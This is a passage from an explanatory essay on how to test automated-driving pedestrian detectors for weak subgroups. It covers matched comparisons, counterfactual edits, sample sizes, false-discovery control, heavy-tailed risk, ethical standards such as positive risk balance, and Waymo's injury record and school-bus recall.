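| Type 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Type 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Type 9 trails type 26 by 0.18 before matching and is slightly ahead afterwards. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that type 9 is not in itself a systematic weakness and call the remaining gaps negligible, though a third of the gap to type 8 persists. For type 23, every gap grows after matching, which suggests that its pedestrians appeared in slightly easier conditions than the others and that this hid part of the weakness.

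The matching also splits the larger slice into pedestrians that were nearest neighbours to pedestrians in the smaller slice and those that were not. The type 26 pedestrians matched to type 9 have an average IoU of 0.38, and the rest of type 26 averages 0.62. Type 9 averages about 0.40, based on the published differences. So the network does about as badly on type 26 as on type 9 when the conditions are similar to those of type 9.

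Type 8 has fewer pedestrians than type 9, so type 9 is split. Its members that resemble type 8 pedestrians average 0.51, and the residual subset averages 0.39. An engineer looking for the real cause would start by checking what sets the residual subset apart. Gannamaneni and colleagues recommend this but do not name a cause.

### Which images to buy

For type 9, they advise against simply generating more images of the same figure. The training data already contain about as many examples of it as of types 4 and 24, and type 8 does well with far fewer. Images of other figures in the conditions of the residual subset would be more useful, once somebody has identified those conditions.

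Type 23 has only half as many examples as type 26, and the paper suggests that adding more could help. This is plausible, but nobody retrained the network to test it, and the experiment gives it only weak support. Type 8 is also rare in the training data, yet it is easy for the network. If type 23 is hard for another reason, such as clothes that blend into the background, extra images might help little.

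### What matching can get wrong

Two of the five attributes, pixel count and box area, depend partly on the figure itself. *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations* (Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila, 2021) notes that CARLA's child figures are about half as tall as its adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. Matching on pixel count tends to pair a child with an adult who is farther away or partly hidden. This removes some of the effect of being a child, which the engineer wanted to measure.

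The network may do poorly on type 9 only because the figure is small. The simulator placed pedestrians at random on predefined stretches of pavement, so no type should be much farther away than another except by chance. But a small figure covers fewer pixels than a larger one at the same distance. Type 9's result is what one would expect if it were one of the simulator's six child figures.

Statisticians distinguish the total effect of an attribute, which includes everything that follows from it, from its direct effect, with those consequences held fixed. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) makes a similar distinction in image editing, between changing only a person's age and also changing related attributes such as baldness. The total effect is what matters for the danger to children, though the direct effect is more useful for choosing a remedy.

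There are also only five attributes. Four of them mostly measure how much of the person appears in the image, and none covers contrast, background or pose. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked how informative the attributes are about IoU by comparing pairs of pedestrians. In randomly chosen pairs, the differences in IoU have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on one attribute lowers this by up to 13%, and matching on all five lowers it somewhat further, to roughly 0.3 judging by their estimates. Two pedestrians who match on all five attributes can therefore still have very different IoUs.

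Some of that variation could come from an unrecorded attribute that accompanies type 23. Random placement makes this less likely in a simulator than on a real street, where construction workers stand among cones and barriers. Matching on distance there would not remove the effect of the barriers. Even if the figure itself causes the weakness, type 23 combines clothes, body shape and skin colour, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

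The threshold is also loose. The distances go up to about 100 metres, so two pedestrians almost 20 metres apart in depth could still count as a match if their other attributes were the same. Most nearest neighbours are probably much closer, but the paper does not report how close they are or how many pairs the threshold removed.

The most serious limitation for safety is that the analysis excludes pedestrians the network missed entirely, which have an IoU of zero. Suppose 100 pedestrians of each of two types appear in identical conditions. The network segments all of the first type with an IoU of 0.6. It does the same for 70 of the second type and misses the other 30. The second type's average IoU is 0.42, but excluding the missed pedestrians raises it to 0.6, so the matched difference is zero. The images were also used for training, so the gaps could differ on new images.

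Gannamaneni and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the standard error can be estimated roughly. Each type has about 940 pedestrians on average. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of a matched difference would be 0.01 if all pairs were independent. They are not, because the same pedestrian can appear in several frames and several pairs can share a member. If the pairs carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error is 0.03. The gaps for type 23 would still be far too large to be chance, but the 0.05 gap between types 8 and 9 could easily be noise.

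*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) gives an example of how to report the uncertainty. It tests whether driving software performs equally well in a Lincoln and a tiny BMW Isetta by running every scenario with both cars. The expected effect of changing the car is zero, and a test fails if the confidence interval excludes zero. One test failed on a very small effect, so a safety case that used this rule would also need a margin for small effects.

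### Changing one attribute and nothing else

In a simulator, engineers can change only the figure, so they don't need matching. In 2021, Gannamaneni and colleagues placed all 26 figures at the same spot, 12 metres in front of the car, each in five orientations, and tested five networks trained from different random starts. The IoU still differed between figures. It was lower for type 12, a child, than for type 26, an adult, although both had about the same number of training examples. The researchers think that physical size, which age only partly determines, probably accounts for most of the difference between children and adults.

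This is better evidence of cause than matching, but it comes from one spot in one scene. When the test was repeated at night under a street lamp, every type did worse, by different amounts. Type 15, which had done well by day, lost more than types 4 and 26, and the IoU for children was consistently below 5%. An effect measured at noon may therefore be much larger after dark. Matching has the advantage of averaging over whatever conditions the data contain.

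More recent work applies the same principle to other parts of the driving task. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) has a simulated car approach a stop sign and changes one variable per experiment, such as a weather setting or an object that partly blocks the sign, so any change in the detections can be attributed to that variable. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects from a CARLA scene one at a time and measures how the car's driving changes. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues, 2026) puts different generated faces on the same 3D body. It uses the results as training data, but the same technique could test whether a detector responds to faces at all.

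Image generators now make such tests possible on real photographs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) adds or removes a pedestrian in the front camera's image, keeps the other inputs fixed and reruns the planner. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into recorded street scenes, and *SparseWAM* (2026) turns daytime scenes into night or heavy rain. All three study planning or driving, so they do not provide miss rates for pedestrians. However, applying night edits to a detector's test images could show how much darkness alone raises its miss rate, which the audits of street photographs could not.

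It is difficult to make sure that an edit changes only one thing. *SparseWAM* warns that an edit can fail unnoticed, for example by altering other road users or the road layout. Two annotators therefore checked every image to confirm that the edit was complete, nothing else had changed and the picture looked real. *ExceptionDrive* uses a vision-language model for the review, which is cheaper but may miss the same details as the system under test.

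A detector may also react to traces of editing that no annotator notices. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes. As a control, the researchers pasted an oval of grey noise into 179 street scenes and asked for an "object on the street". The detector marked the oval in 162 of them. The researchers still consider edited images a reasonable test, partly because the detector ignored the other 17 ovals. This suggests that the content matters too.

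A better control is to replace an object with a generated copy of itself. Any drop in the detector's scores then indicates how much of a measured effect could come from the editing itself. *MObI* (2025) does this in driving scenes recorded with cameras and lidar, and finds a modest drop. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes such a test with 372 objects.

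Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the original photographs and 130 after an editor dresses them all in reflective jackets. If it misses 80 when the same editor gives them ordinary coats instead, the edit adds 30 misses even without the jackets, so only about 50 of the 80 misses added in the jacket version are due to the jackets.

### When a safety case needs the cause

A weakness is enough to reject a safety claim, even if we don't know what causes it. If a detector misses a third of some group under the conditions in which the car will operate, it does not find that group reliably. The IIHS researchers do not know why two cars failed to brake for reflective strips, but anyone arguing that those cars are safe at night would still have to address the result. We also don't need to know the cause to decide to keep a car off certain roads until the problem is solved.

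Engineers need to know the cause of a weakness when conditions change. In the invented table, type 9 has a miss rate of 33% because most of its members are far away. In a town where 80% of them are near, the rate would fall to 12%. If type 9 itself were the cause, the rate would stay near 33%. An engineer who knows only the overall rate cannot tell which of these rates to expect.

Developers also need to know the cause to choose a remedy and to name the triggering condition in an analysis under ISO 21448. If the list gives "type 9" when the problem is distance, it leaves out the distant pedestrians of type 26, whom the network misses just as often. When matching makes a gap disappear, the developer should replace the entry with the attribute that explains the gap. The original entry has to stay on the list until someone identifies that attribute.

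## How many weak subsets remain unfound

A list of weaknesses, however well explained, contains only those that somebody has found. A safety case also has to account for the slices that nobody examined and the ones that looked fine. Tests can show that no serious weakness remains only if they cover the dangerous slices and include enough pedestrians in each slice to reveal a weakness. These two requirements conflict, because every condition that makes a slice more specific also makes it smaller.

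### Counting the slices

The artificial table that Gannamaneni and colleagues searched has nine yes-or-no dimensions, which give 162 slices of one or two attributes. Slices with three attributes add 672 (84 ways to choose three dimensions, each with 8 combinations), for a total of 834.

A real operational design domain has far more than nine dimensions. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, list what developers should consider under four headings: operating conditions, the objects and events a car has to respond to, its own manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. The lists contain 50 entries, and most entries contain several conditions. One entry includes wind, icing, glare and vibration, and another includes street festivals, funeral processions and farm animals.

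Even if each entry were a single yes-or-no attribute, there would be 5,000 slices defined by one or two attributes and 161,800 defined by up to three. Some entries, such as tyre pressure, have little to do with whether a camera detects a pedestrian, but the lists hardly mention clothing or pose.

Koopman and Fratrik want developers either to exclude each combination from the operational design domain or to ensure the car handles it. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because unlikely events happen often across a large fleet. A narrow domain like SMIRK's excludes many combinations at once. But Koopman and Fratrik call their own lists "almost certainly incomplete" and point out that a combination can be dangerous even if the car handles each part of it separately.

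A computer can work through 161,800 slices quickly. What engineers lack is pedestrians to put in them.

### Three hundred pedestrians without a miss

Suppose a detector finds all *n* pedestrians in a slice. If its true miss rate there is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

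The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. An upper limit of 1% on the miss rate therefore requires about 300 pedestrians if the detector misses none of them. For the same limit, the engineer needs 473 pedestrians if the detector misses one and 628 if it misses two.

For rare slices, the number of pedestrians in the whole test set matters more, since engineers who collect images at random have to gather everyone else as well:

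| Miss rate to rule out | Pedestrians in the slice, none missed | Test set if the slice is 1% of it | Test set if the slice is 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

These totals are small next to the trillion or more frames that Gottschalk and colleagues estimated for a direct proof of safety, but existing data sets often fall short of them. Only 68 children appeared in the night photographs from EuroCity Persons. A detector that found all 68 could still have a true miss rate of 4.3%. The corresponding rate for the imaginary test set with twelve wheelchair users is 22%.

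A good detector can also fail the test by bad luck. If it misses 0.5% of the people in a slice, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of finding 300 in a row. Giving it about a 90% chance of passing takes a test that uses roughly 2,600 pedestrians and allows some misses. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends that experts first judge what true failure rates are feasible, then choose sample sizes that give the safety argument a good chance of success with as little data as possible.

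One test set can cover many slices, because each pedestrian belongs to 129 of the 834 slices. If engineers could choose every pedestrian's attributes, as in a simulator, 2,400 people would be enough to put 300 in every three-attribute slice. On a real street, they can't choose. If three attributes each apply to 5% of pedestrians and occur independently, one person in 8,000 has all three, and collecting 300 such people at random requires 2.4 million pedestrians.

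Even the ideal set of 2,400 would be a hard test. Each of its three-attribute slices has exactly 300 members, so a single miss makes some slices fail. A detector that misses one person in a thousand in every slice has only a 9% chance of passing, even though its miss rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. To show that every slice meets a limit, a safety case therefore needs either much more data or a looser limit for some slices.

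#### Why video frames count for less

All these numbers hold only if the samples are independent, and neighbouring video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 300 frames could come from ten people filmed for one second each. If the detector either always finds a given person or always misses them, the frames amount to ten observations, and a test with no misses would support only a miss rate below 26%.

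Whether images count as independent evidence also depends on the claim. SMIRK's 67,534 verification images of its one child figure are good evidence about that child figure in many positions, but they are a sample of one for a claim about children in general. Similarly, 300 different construction workers photographed on one building site may all wear the same jacket, so their images may not be independent evidence about construction workers in general.

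### Eight false alarms

Testing many slices can also flag some that aren't weak. If all 162 slices are sound and an engineer tests each at the 5% level, about eight will look weak by chance. With 834 slices, about 42 will. Overlap between slices doesn't change these averages, but it makes false alarms cluster. For example, a few chance misses among people with umbrellas can make "umbrella", "umbrella, adult" and "umbrella, by day" all look weak.

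*Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false alarm among *m* independent slices as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, where α is the significance level of each test. For 162 slices, each tested at the 5% level, that chance is 99.98%.

The simplest remedy, as *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. The engineer then flags a slice only if a sound slice would perform that badly by chance less than 0.03% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 162 slices below 5%.

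The correction makes real weaknesses easier to overlook. For example, the detector might have a true miss rate of 15% on a slice of 100 pedestrians, compared with 5% elsewhere. Without the correction, the engineer flags the slice if the detector misses at least ten people, which happens 94% of the time. With the correction, the threshold rises to 15 people, and the engineer finds the weakness only 54% of the time.

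Other procedures limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works like this:

1. For each slice, calculate the chance that a sound slice would look at least this bad (its p-value).
2. Sort the 162 p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last position *k* where the p-value is no larger than *k* × 0.05 / 162, and flag every slice up to that position.

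If this procedure flags 20 slices, about one should be a false alarm. The twentieth slice needs a p-value of at most 0.6%, a threshold twenty times as high as Bonferroni's. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* compares both methods with alpha-investing, which draws on a false-alarm budget for each test and replenishes it after each discovery. Alpha-investing suits searches that start with the slices most likely to be weak.

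*SubROC* (2025) divides the data in two, searches one half for weak subgroups and tests the shortlist on the other half. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the slices overlap. Splitting the data leaves fewer tests to correct for, but also fewer pedestrians for each test. In the example with 100 pedestrians, suppose the slice is one of ten on the shortlist and 50 of its pedestrians are in the second half. Even with the simple Bonferroni correction, the engineer confirms the weakness only 48% of the time, slightly less often than without the split. The main benefit is an unbiased estimate of the miss rate, because it excludes the images that made the slice look suspicious.

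Engineers also revise their hypotheses as they go, for example from "umbrella" to "low umbrella", and test the new version on the same images. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) offers a method that guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate across a sequence of tests, but leaves open how to handle reused data and modified hypotheses. For now, the safest approach is to test each revised hypothesis on fresh images.

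Overlooking a real weakness can lead to a pedestrian's death, while a false alarm only means that the developer collects a few hundred more images of people with umbrellas. It therefore makes sense to screen slices without a correction, collect new images for everything that looks weak, and use the strict threshold only to decide which weaknesses to call confirmed. None of these corrections helps show that the remaining slices are safe, which still requires enough pedestrians in each slice.

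### Choosing frames by risk

If engineers can't examine every slice, they have to decide where to look first. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a protocol called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) for this. A language model suggests risky slices, and engineers review them and keep those that simple signals can identify. Each slice gets a weight proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

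Overreliance is the danger that a good average makes people trust the detector too much in a particular condition. The weight given to each slice is a judgement rather than a measurement. In the trial, the weights were 0.23 for pedestrians near or overlapping a vehicle, 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for motion blur. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, so a crowded frame with small pedestrians near a vehicle scores 0.46.

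Hüger scored 1,000 frames from a public driving data set and selected the top 200. He counted a frame as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Of the selected frames, 98.5% were critical failures, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames and 35.0% of 200 frames chosen by a simple rule of thumb.

Most of that difference comes from the definition of "critical failure". A missed pedestrian counts only if the frame belongs to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to none. Random selection could therefore be expected to score at most about 37%. A random 200 frames would include about 73 from the slices, and 68 frames in the random set counted as critical failures. So the detector probably missed somebody in more than nine out of ten slice frames, even when the frames were not selected by risk.

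Hüger also used a detector that performed very poorly on these images, the smallest version of YOLOv8, which missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set. A detector like that misses somebody in almost any frame with people in it. With a better detector, crowded frames would be more likely to count as failures. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians independently, it misses at least one in 2% of frames with a single pedestrian and in 33% of frames with twenty. In the selected set, the 166 frames with the "small pedestrian" tag contained about 13 people each.

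The selected frames were easier per pedestrian, with a miss rate of 87.3%. One likely reason is that the tags for small pedestrians, crowds and nearby vehicles came from a detector's own output. A frame can get the "small pedestrian" tag only if the detector finds a small pedestrian. If it misses everybody in a sharp daylight frame, the frame scores zero and RISC does not select it, although this is the failure an engineer would most want to see. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's failures. Tagging frames with a different model, or from human annotations where they exist, would reduce the problem.

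The protocol can't find conditions that the pool lacks. Night had the second-highest weight, but only two of the 1,000 frames were night scenes. RISC selected both, but two frames are too few to support a claim about darkness. It selected none of the three frames with glare. The language model's suggestions also included interactions at crosswalks, but the simple signals couldn't identify them reliably, so that slice was dropped from the trial.

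RISC's reporting rule is more useful than its headline result. It requires the report to give the measured performance for each slice and identify slices with too little evidence, such as night and glare in the trial. The rule sets no threshold for "too little", but the 3/*p* calculation can provide one. An assessor learns much more from "No misses among 30 independent pedestrians, so the miss rate could still be 10%" than from a tick beside "night".

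### A heavy tail of rare conditions

Some weak subsets will be missing from every practical test set. Whether that matters depends on how much of the total risk they carry between them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

| | Few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
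| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear in the test | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after developers fix every kind they saw | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The cars have the same average record before the repairs, but on the road with many rare surprises, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs make the car only 1% safer. Statisticians call this distribution of surprises heavy-tailed. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never lead to acceptable safety on such a road. The car would also need to recognise when something is unfamiliar and stay safe anyway.

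He does not claim to know how heavy the tail is, and his 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A developer can get some idea by counting how often each kind of surprise recurs. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If they come from a hundred common kinds, each kind turns up about ten times. If they come from a hundred thousand rare kinds, about 990 of the surprises belong to a kind that has appeared only once.

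Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. On the road with rare surprises, this share is 99%. The result depends on how finely the developer sorts the surprises, because a broad kind such as "pedestrian in unusual clothes" will repeat much sooner than a narrow one such as "pedestrian in a yellow raincoat beside a red light".

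Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that new combinations of ordinary things make the tail especially long. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is waiting to cross, while a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole may be directing traffic. He also mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. High-visibility clothing is common on the road, so a condition can be rare in the data even when drivers meet it often.

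### What a large fleet can find

Companies with large fleets reply that they don't have to wait for accidents. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which an automated critic searches millions of road miles a week for poor driving. Software labels the relevant data, engineers retrain the models, and simulations test the result. A company can also search its fleet's recordings for examples of a particular subset. If a test set has only twelve wheelchair users, a company with 200 million miles of driving can probably find hundreds more.

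Mileage alone doesn't show how many weak subsets remain unfound. In Koopman's hypothetical example, 200 million miles of driving would reveal 86% of the common kinds of surprise but only 0.2% of the rare ones. Tesla has driven much further with its supervised system. In January 2026, Elon Musk said safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Carscoops reported in May that Tesla had passed that total and still seemed far from an unsupervised version. A heavy tail of rare surprises could explain this, but so could other causes, such as limits of Tesla's sensors or models. At the reported 29 million miles a day, covering 100 billion miles would take more than nine years.

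Simulation can supply events that the fleet has never encountered. Waymo (2026) uses a generative model trained on a large and varied set of videos to produce camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. In 2018, Koopman objected that simulation only tests what somebody has thought of. A model trained on general video weakens this objection because it can add details nobody asked for. But engineers still choose most of the scenes, and simulating an event does not measure how often it happens on real roads.

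The best reply to Koopman's calculation is that it assumes each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Neural networks can generalise, so training on yellow raincoats may also help with orange ones. If each of the thousand repairs also removed 50 related kinds that had never appeared, the car would go about two million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. The main dispute is therefore how far repairs carry over to unseen cases, which may vary with the kind of weakness.

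Sometimes a repair does not even solve the problem it was meant for. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. CBS News reported at least four more violations by January, and Waymo replied that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely every week. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, American regulators began examining whether the update was adequate in November 2026, since most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The case matters for Koopman's calculation, which assumes that every repair works, but it is not evidence of a heavy tail, because these were failures of driving behaviour in a common, well-known situation.

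Koopman accepts that catching every rare case is unnecessary, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. Until the risk is that low, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants. They can help with a confusing junction if the car requests help, but it won't request help with a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

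## Whether a good average record makes a system acceptable

The last premise of the argument from average performance is that a low enough average risk is acceptable. No test set can settle this, because the dispute is about whether saving many lives makes up for losing a few others. Three positions dominate the debate about automated driving.

### Three standards

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission, whose *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) contains twenty rules. The second allows governments to license automated systems only if they can be expected to produce "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission calls this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it positive risk balance.

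The commission's full position is stricter than that phrase suggests. The same rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations. The fifth rule calls for cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and the third allows remaining risks if technology cannot avoid them and the overall balance is positive. If a detector often misses road workers and a few thousand more training images would fix this, the risk to road workers is avoidable.

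The commission also considered cars programmed to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash. It thought this could be justified if the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so the programming is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. Its reasoning also applies to detection errors, though it was not writing about them. A weakness in detecting road workers violates the equal-risk condition, because road workers know in advance that they are at greater risk.

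Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting for near-perfect cars in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from the American policy research organisation. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of their 500 scenarios:

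- Cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070.
- Regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term in any scenario they tried. The model assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more, which is plausible for common problems but less so if most of the danger comes from a heavy tail of rare ones. It also counts only total deaths, so it can't show who dies. Kalra herself thinks the right answer is "probably somewhere in between", because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. (Her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when the report came out. RAND states that this had no influence on it.)

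The third position comes from Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient". They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They have three main objections to relying on the total:

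- The risk may shift to an identifiable group. Their examples include road workers, children, people with mobility restrictions and people in distinctive ethnic clothing, several of whom resemble the weak subsets that researchers have measured in pedestrian detectors.
- The same harm may keep recurring although a design change could prevent it at reasonable cost.
- A car may drive in a way that would be negligent for a human. Courts don't offset one death against lives saved elsewhere, or as Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

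Much of their case is a prediction that the public will reject such outcomes. That prediction could be wrong, and the public could also be wrong to reject them. But the concern about risk transfer also has ethical support. They cite a 2020 European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes the milder recommendation that anyone setting a risk target consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

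### Four hundred lives saved, forty more road workers killed

Suppose human drivers in a country of 10 million people kill 1,000 people a year. Automated cars would do much better overall, but their detectors often miss people in high-visibility clothing. If they replaced all human drivers, yearly deaths would change like this:

| Victims | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
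| People in vehicles | 700 | 350 | −50% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 280 | 190 | −32% |
| Road workers on duty | 20 | 60 | +200% |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |

The cars pass if positive risk balance is the only test, since they cause 600 deaths rather than 1,000. Kalra and Groves's reasoning also favours introducing them now. If the developers need six months to fix the weakness, waiting would lead to 200 more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen would reject the cars until road workers are at least as safe as they were with human drivers. The commission's full rules suggest a position between these two, because the balance is positive but the cars triple the risk to one group, which the developers could avoid.

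A fourth option is to keep the automated cars away from roadworks and let people drive there. Road worker deaths would then go back to 20. If roadworks account for 5% of all miles and other deaths are spread evenly over the miles, everyone else would lose 5% of the benefit, or 22 of the 440 lives saved, so their deaths would rise from 540 to 562. The total would be 582, lower than the 600 with automated cars everywhere. The commission's fifth rule mentions this kind of remedy, limiting the cars to traffic environments they can control.

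The three positions therefore conflict less often than they seem to. Restricting the cars saves 40 road workers but causes 4.4 other deaths for each percent of miles the restriction covers, so it reduces total deaths as long as roadworks account for less than about 9% of miles. Above that, it still protects road workers but increases total deaths, and the positions do conflict.

It also matters whether people can leave the weak subset. With 200,000 road workers, each worker's yearly risk on duty rises from 100 in a million to 300 in a million. Their off-duty risk falls like everyone else's, from about 98 in a million to 54, but this is far too little to make up for the increase. Suppose instead that the weak subset is "people in dark clothes at night" and everyone spends about the same amount of time in it. The same 40 extra deaths are then spread over the whole population, and everybody's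 yearly risk falls by 40%. The vaccination argument works well in this case but badly for the road workers. In practice, people differ a lot in how often they walk at night, so most weak subsets lie somewhere between the two cases.

A strict rule that no group's risk may rise is workable only for groups named in advance, because among hundreds of small groups, several will show an increase by chance. For the named groups, a sensible standard is that overall risk must fall, and no group's risk may rise if a repair or restriction could prevent the increase without causing more deaths than it prevents.

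### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's robotaxis now provide enough data to apply these standards to a real fleet. Its latest comparison, announced in September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. The table gives how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

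| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports companies must send to the US regulator. The human crash rate comes from police reports and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

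That adjustment raises the human rate for all injury crashes by almost half, from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower than the unadjusted human rate. The figures for serious injuries include no such adjustment.

Critics have better arguments about which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Koopman and Widen object to comparing new automated cars with an average that includes drunk drivers and twelve-year-old cars with outdated safety equipment. Some of the benefit could then come from features such as automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have. Waymo answers that it measures the effect on traffic as it is now. An alert, sober driver in a new car would certainly be safer than the average, but would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes. The comparison also doesn't account for time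 of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. This limits where the result applies, but doesn't make it wrong for those roads.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause 3.7 deaths on average over Waymo's distance, with a 2.5% chance of causing none. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies had driven only a few million miles each. They were right that this was too little to judge net safety, but their objection no longer holds for injuries.

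So Waymo has a positive risk balance for injuries, and Kalra and Groves would see the 841 avoided injury crashes as harm that waiting would have allowed. There is also no sign that risk has shifted to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Koopman and Widen worried about robotaxis that brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. Waymo's smallest improvement is in crashes of this type, but it still has about half as many of them as human drivers.

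#### What the record can show about smaller groups

The pedestrian figures are informative even about groups that Waymo does not list separately. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. Even if all seven involved children, Waymo would have done worse than human drivers for children only if children normally account for less than 7.5% of human drivers' injury crashes with pedestrians. The same threshold applies to any other group of pedestrians, so this average is reassuring about fairly small groups too.

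Waymo's crash record is not reassuring about very small groups. If wheelchair users normally account for 1% of these crashes, human drivers would have had about one crash involving a wheelchair user. If two of Waymo's seven crashes involved wheelchair users, that would be about twice the human rate, but a system with the human rate would still have two or more by chance about 24% of the time. So we can't tell from the record whether Waymo's system has a serious weakness with wheelchair users or none at all.

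Before releasing each version of its software, Waymo claims in a separate safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that claim, not as the basis for it.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop arm and flashes its lights to let children on or off. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop in Austin and Atlanta in autumn 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes one in which a student had just crossed in front of the bus and was still in the road.

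These events hardly affect the injury record, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds no injuries to it. In a statement on the recall, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure can be correct even if the cars also drive past stopped school buses.

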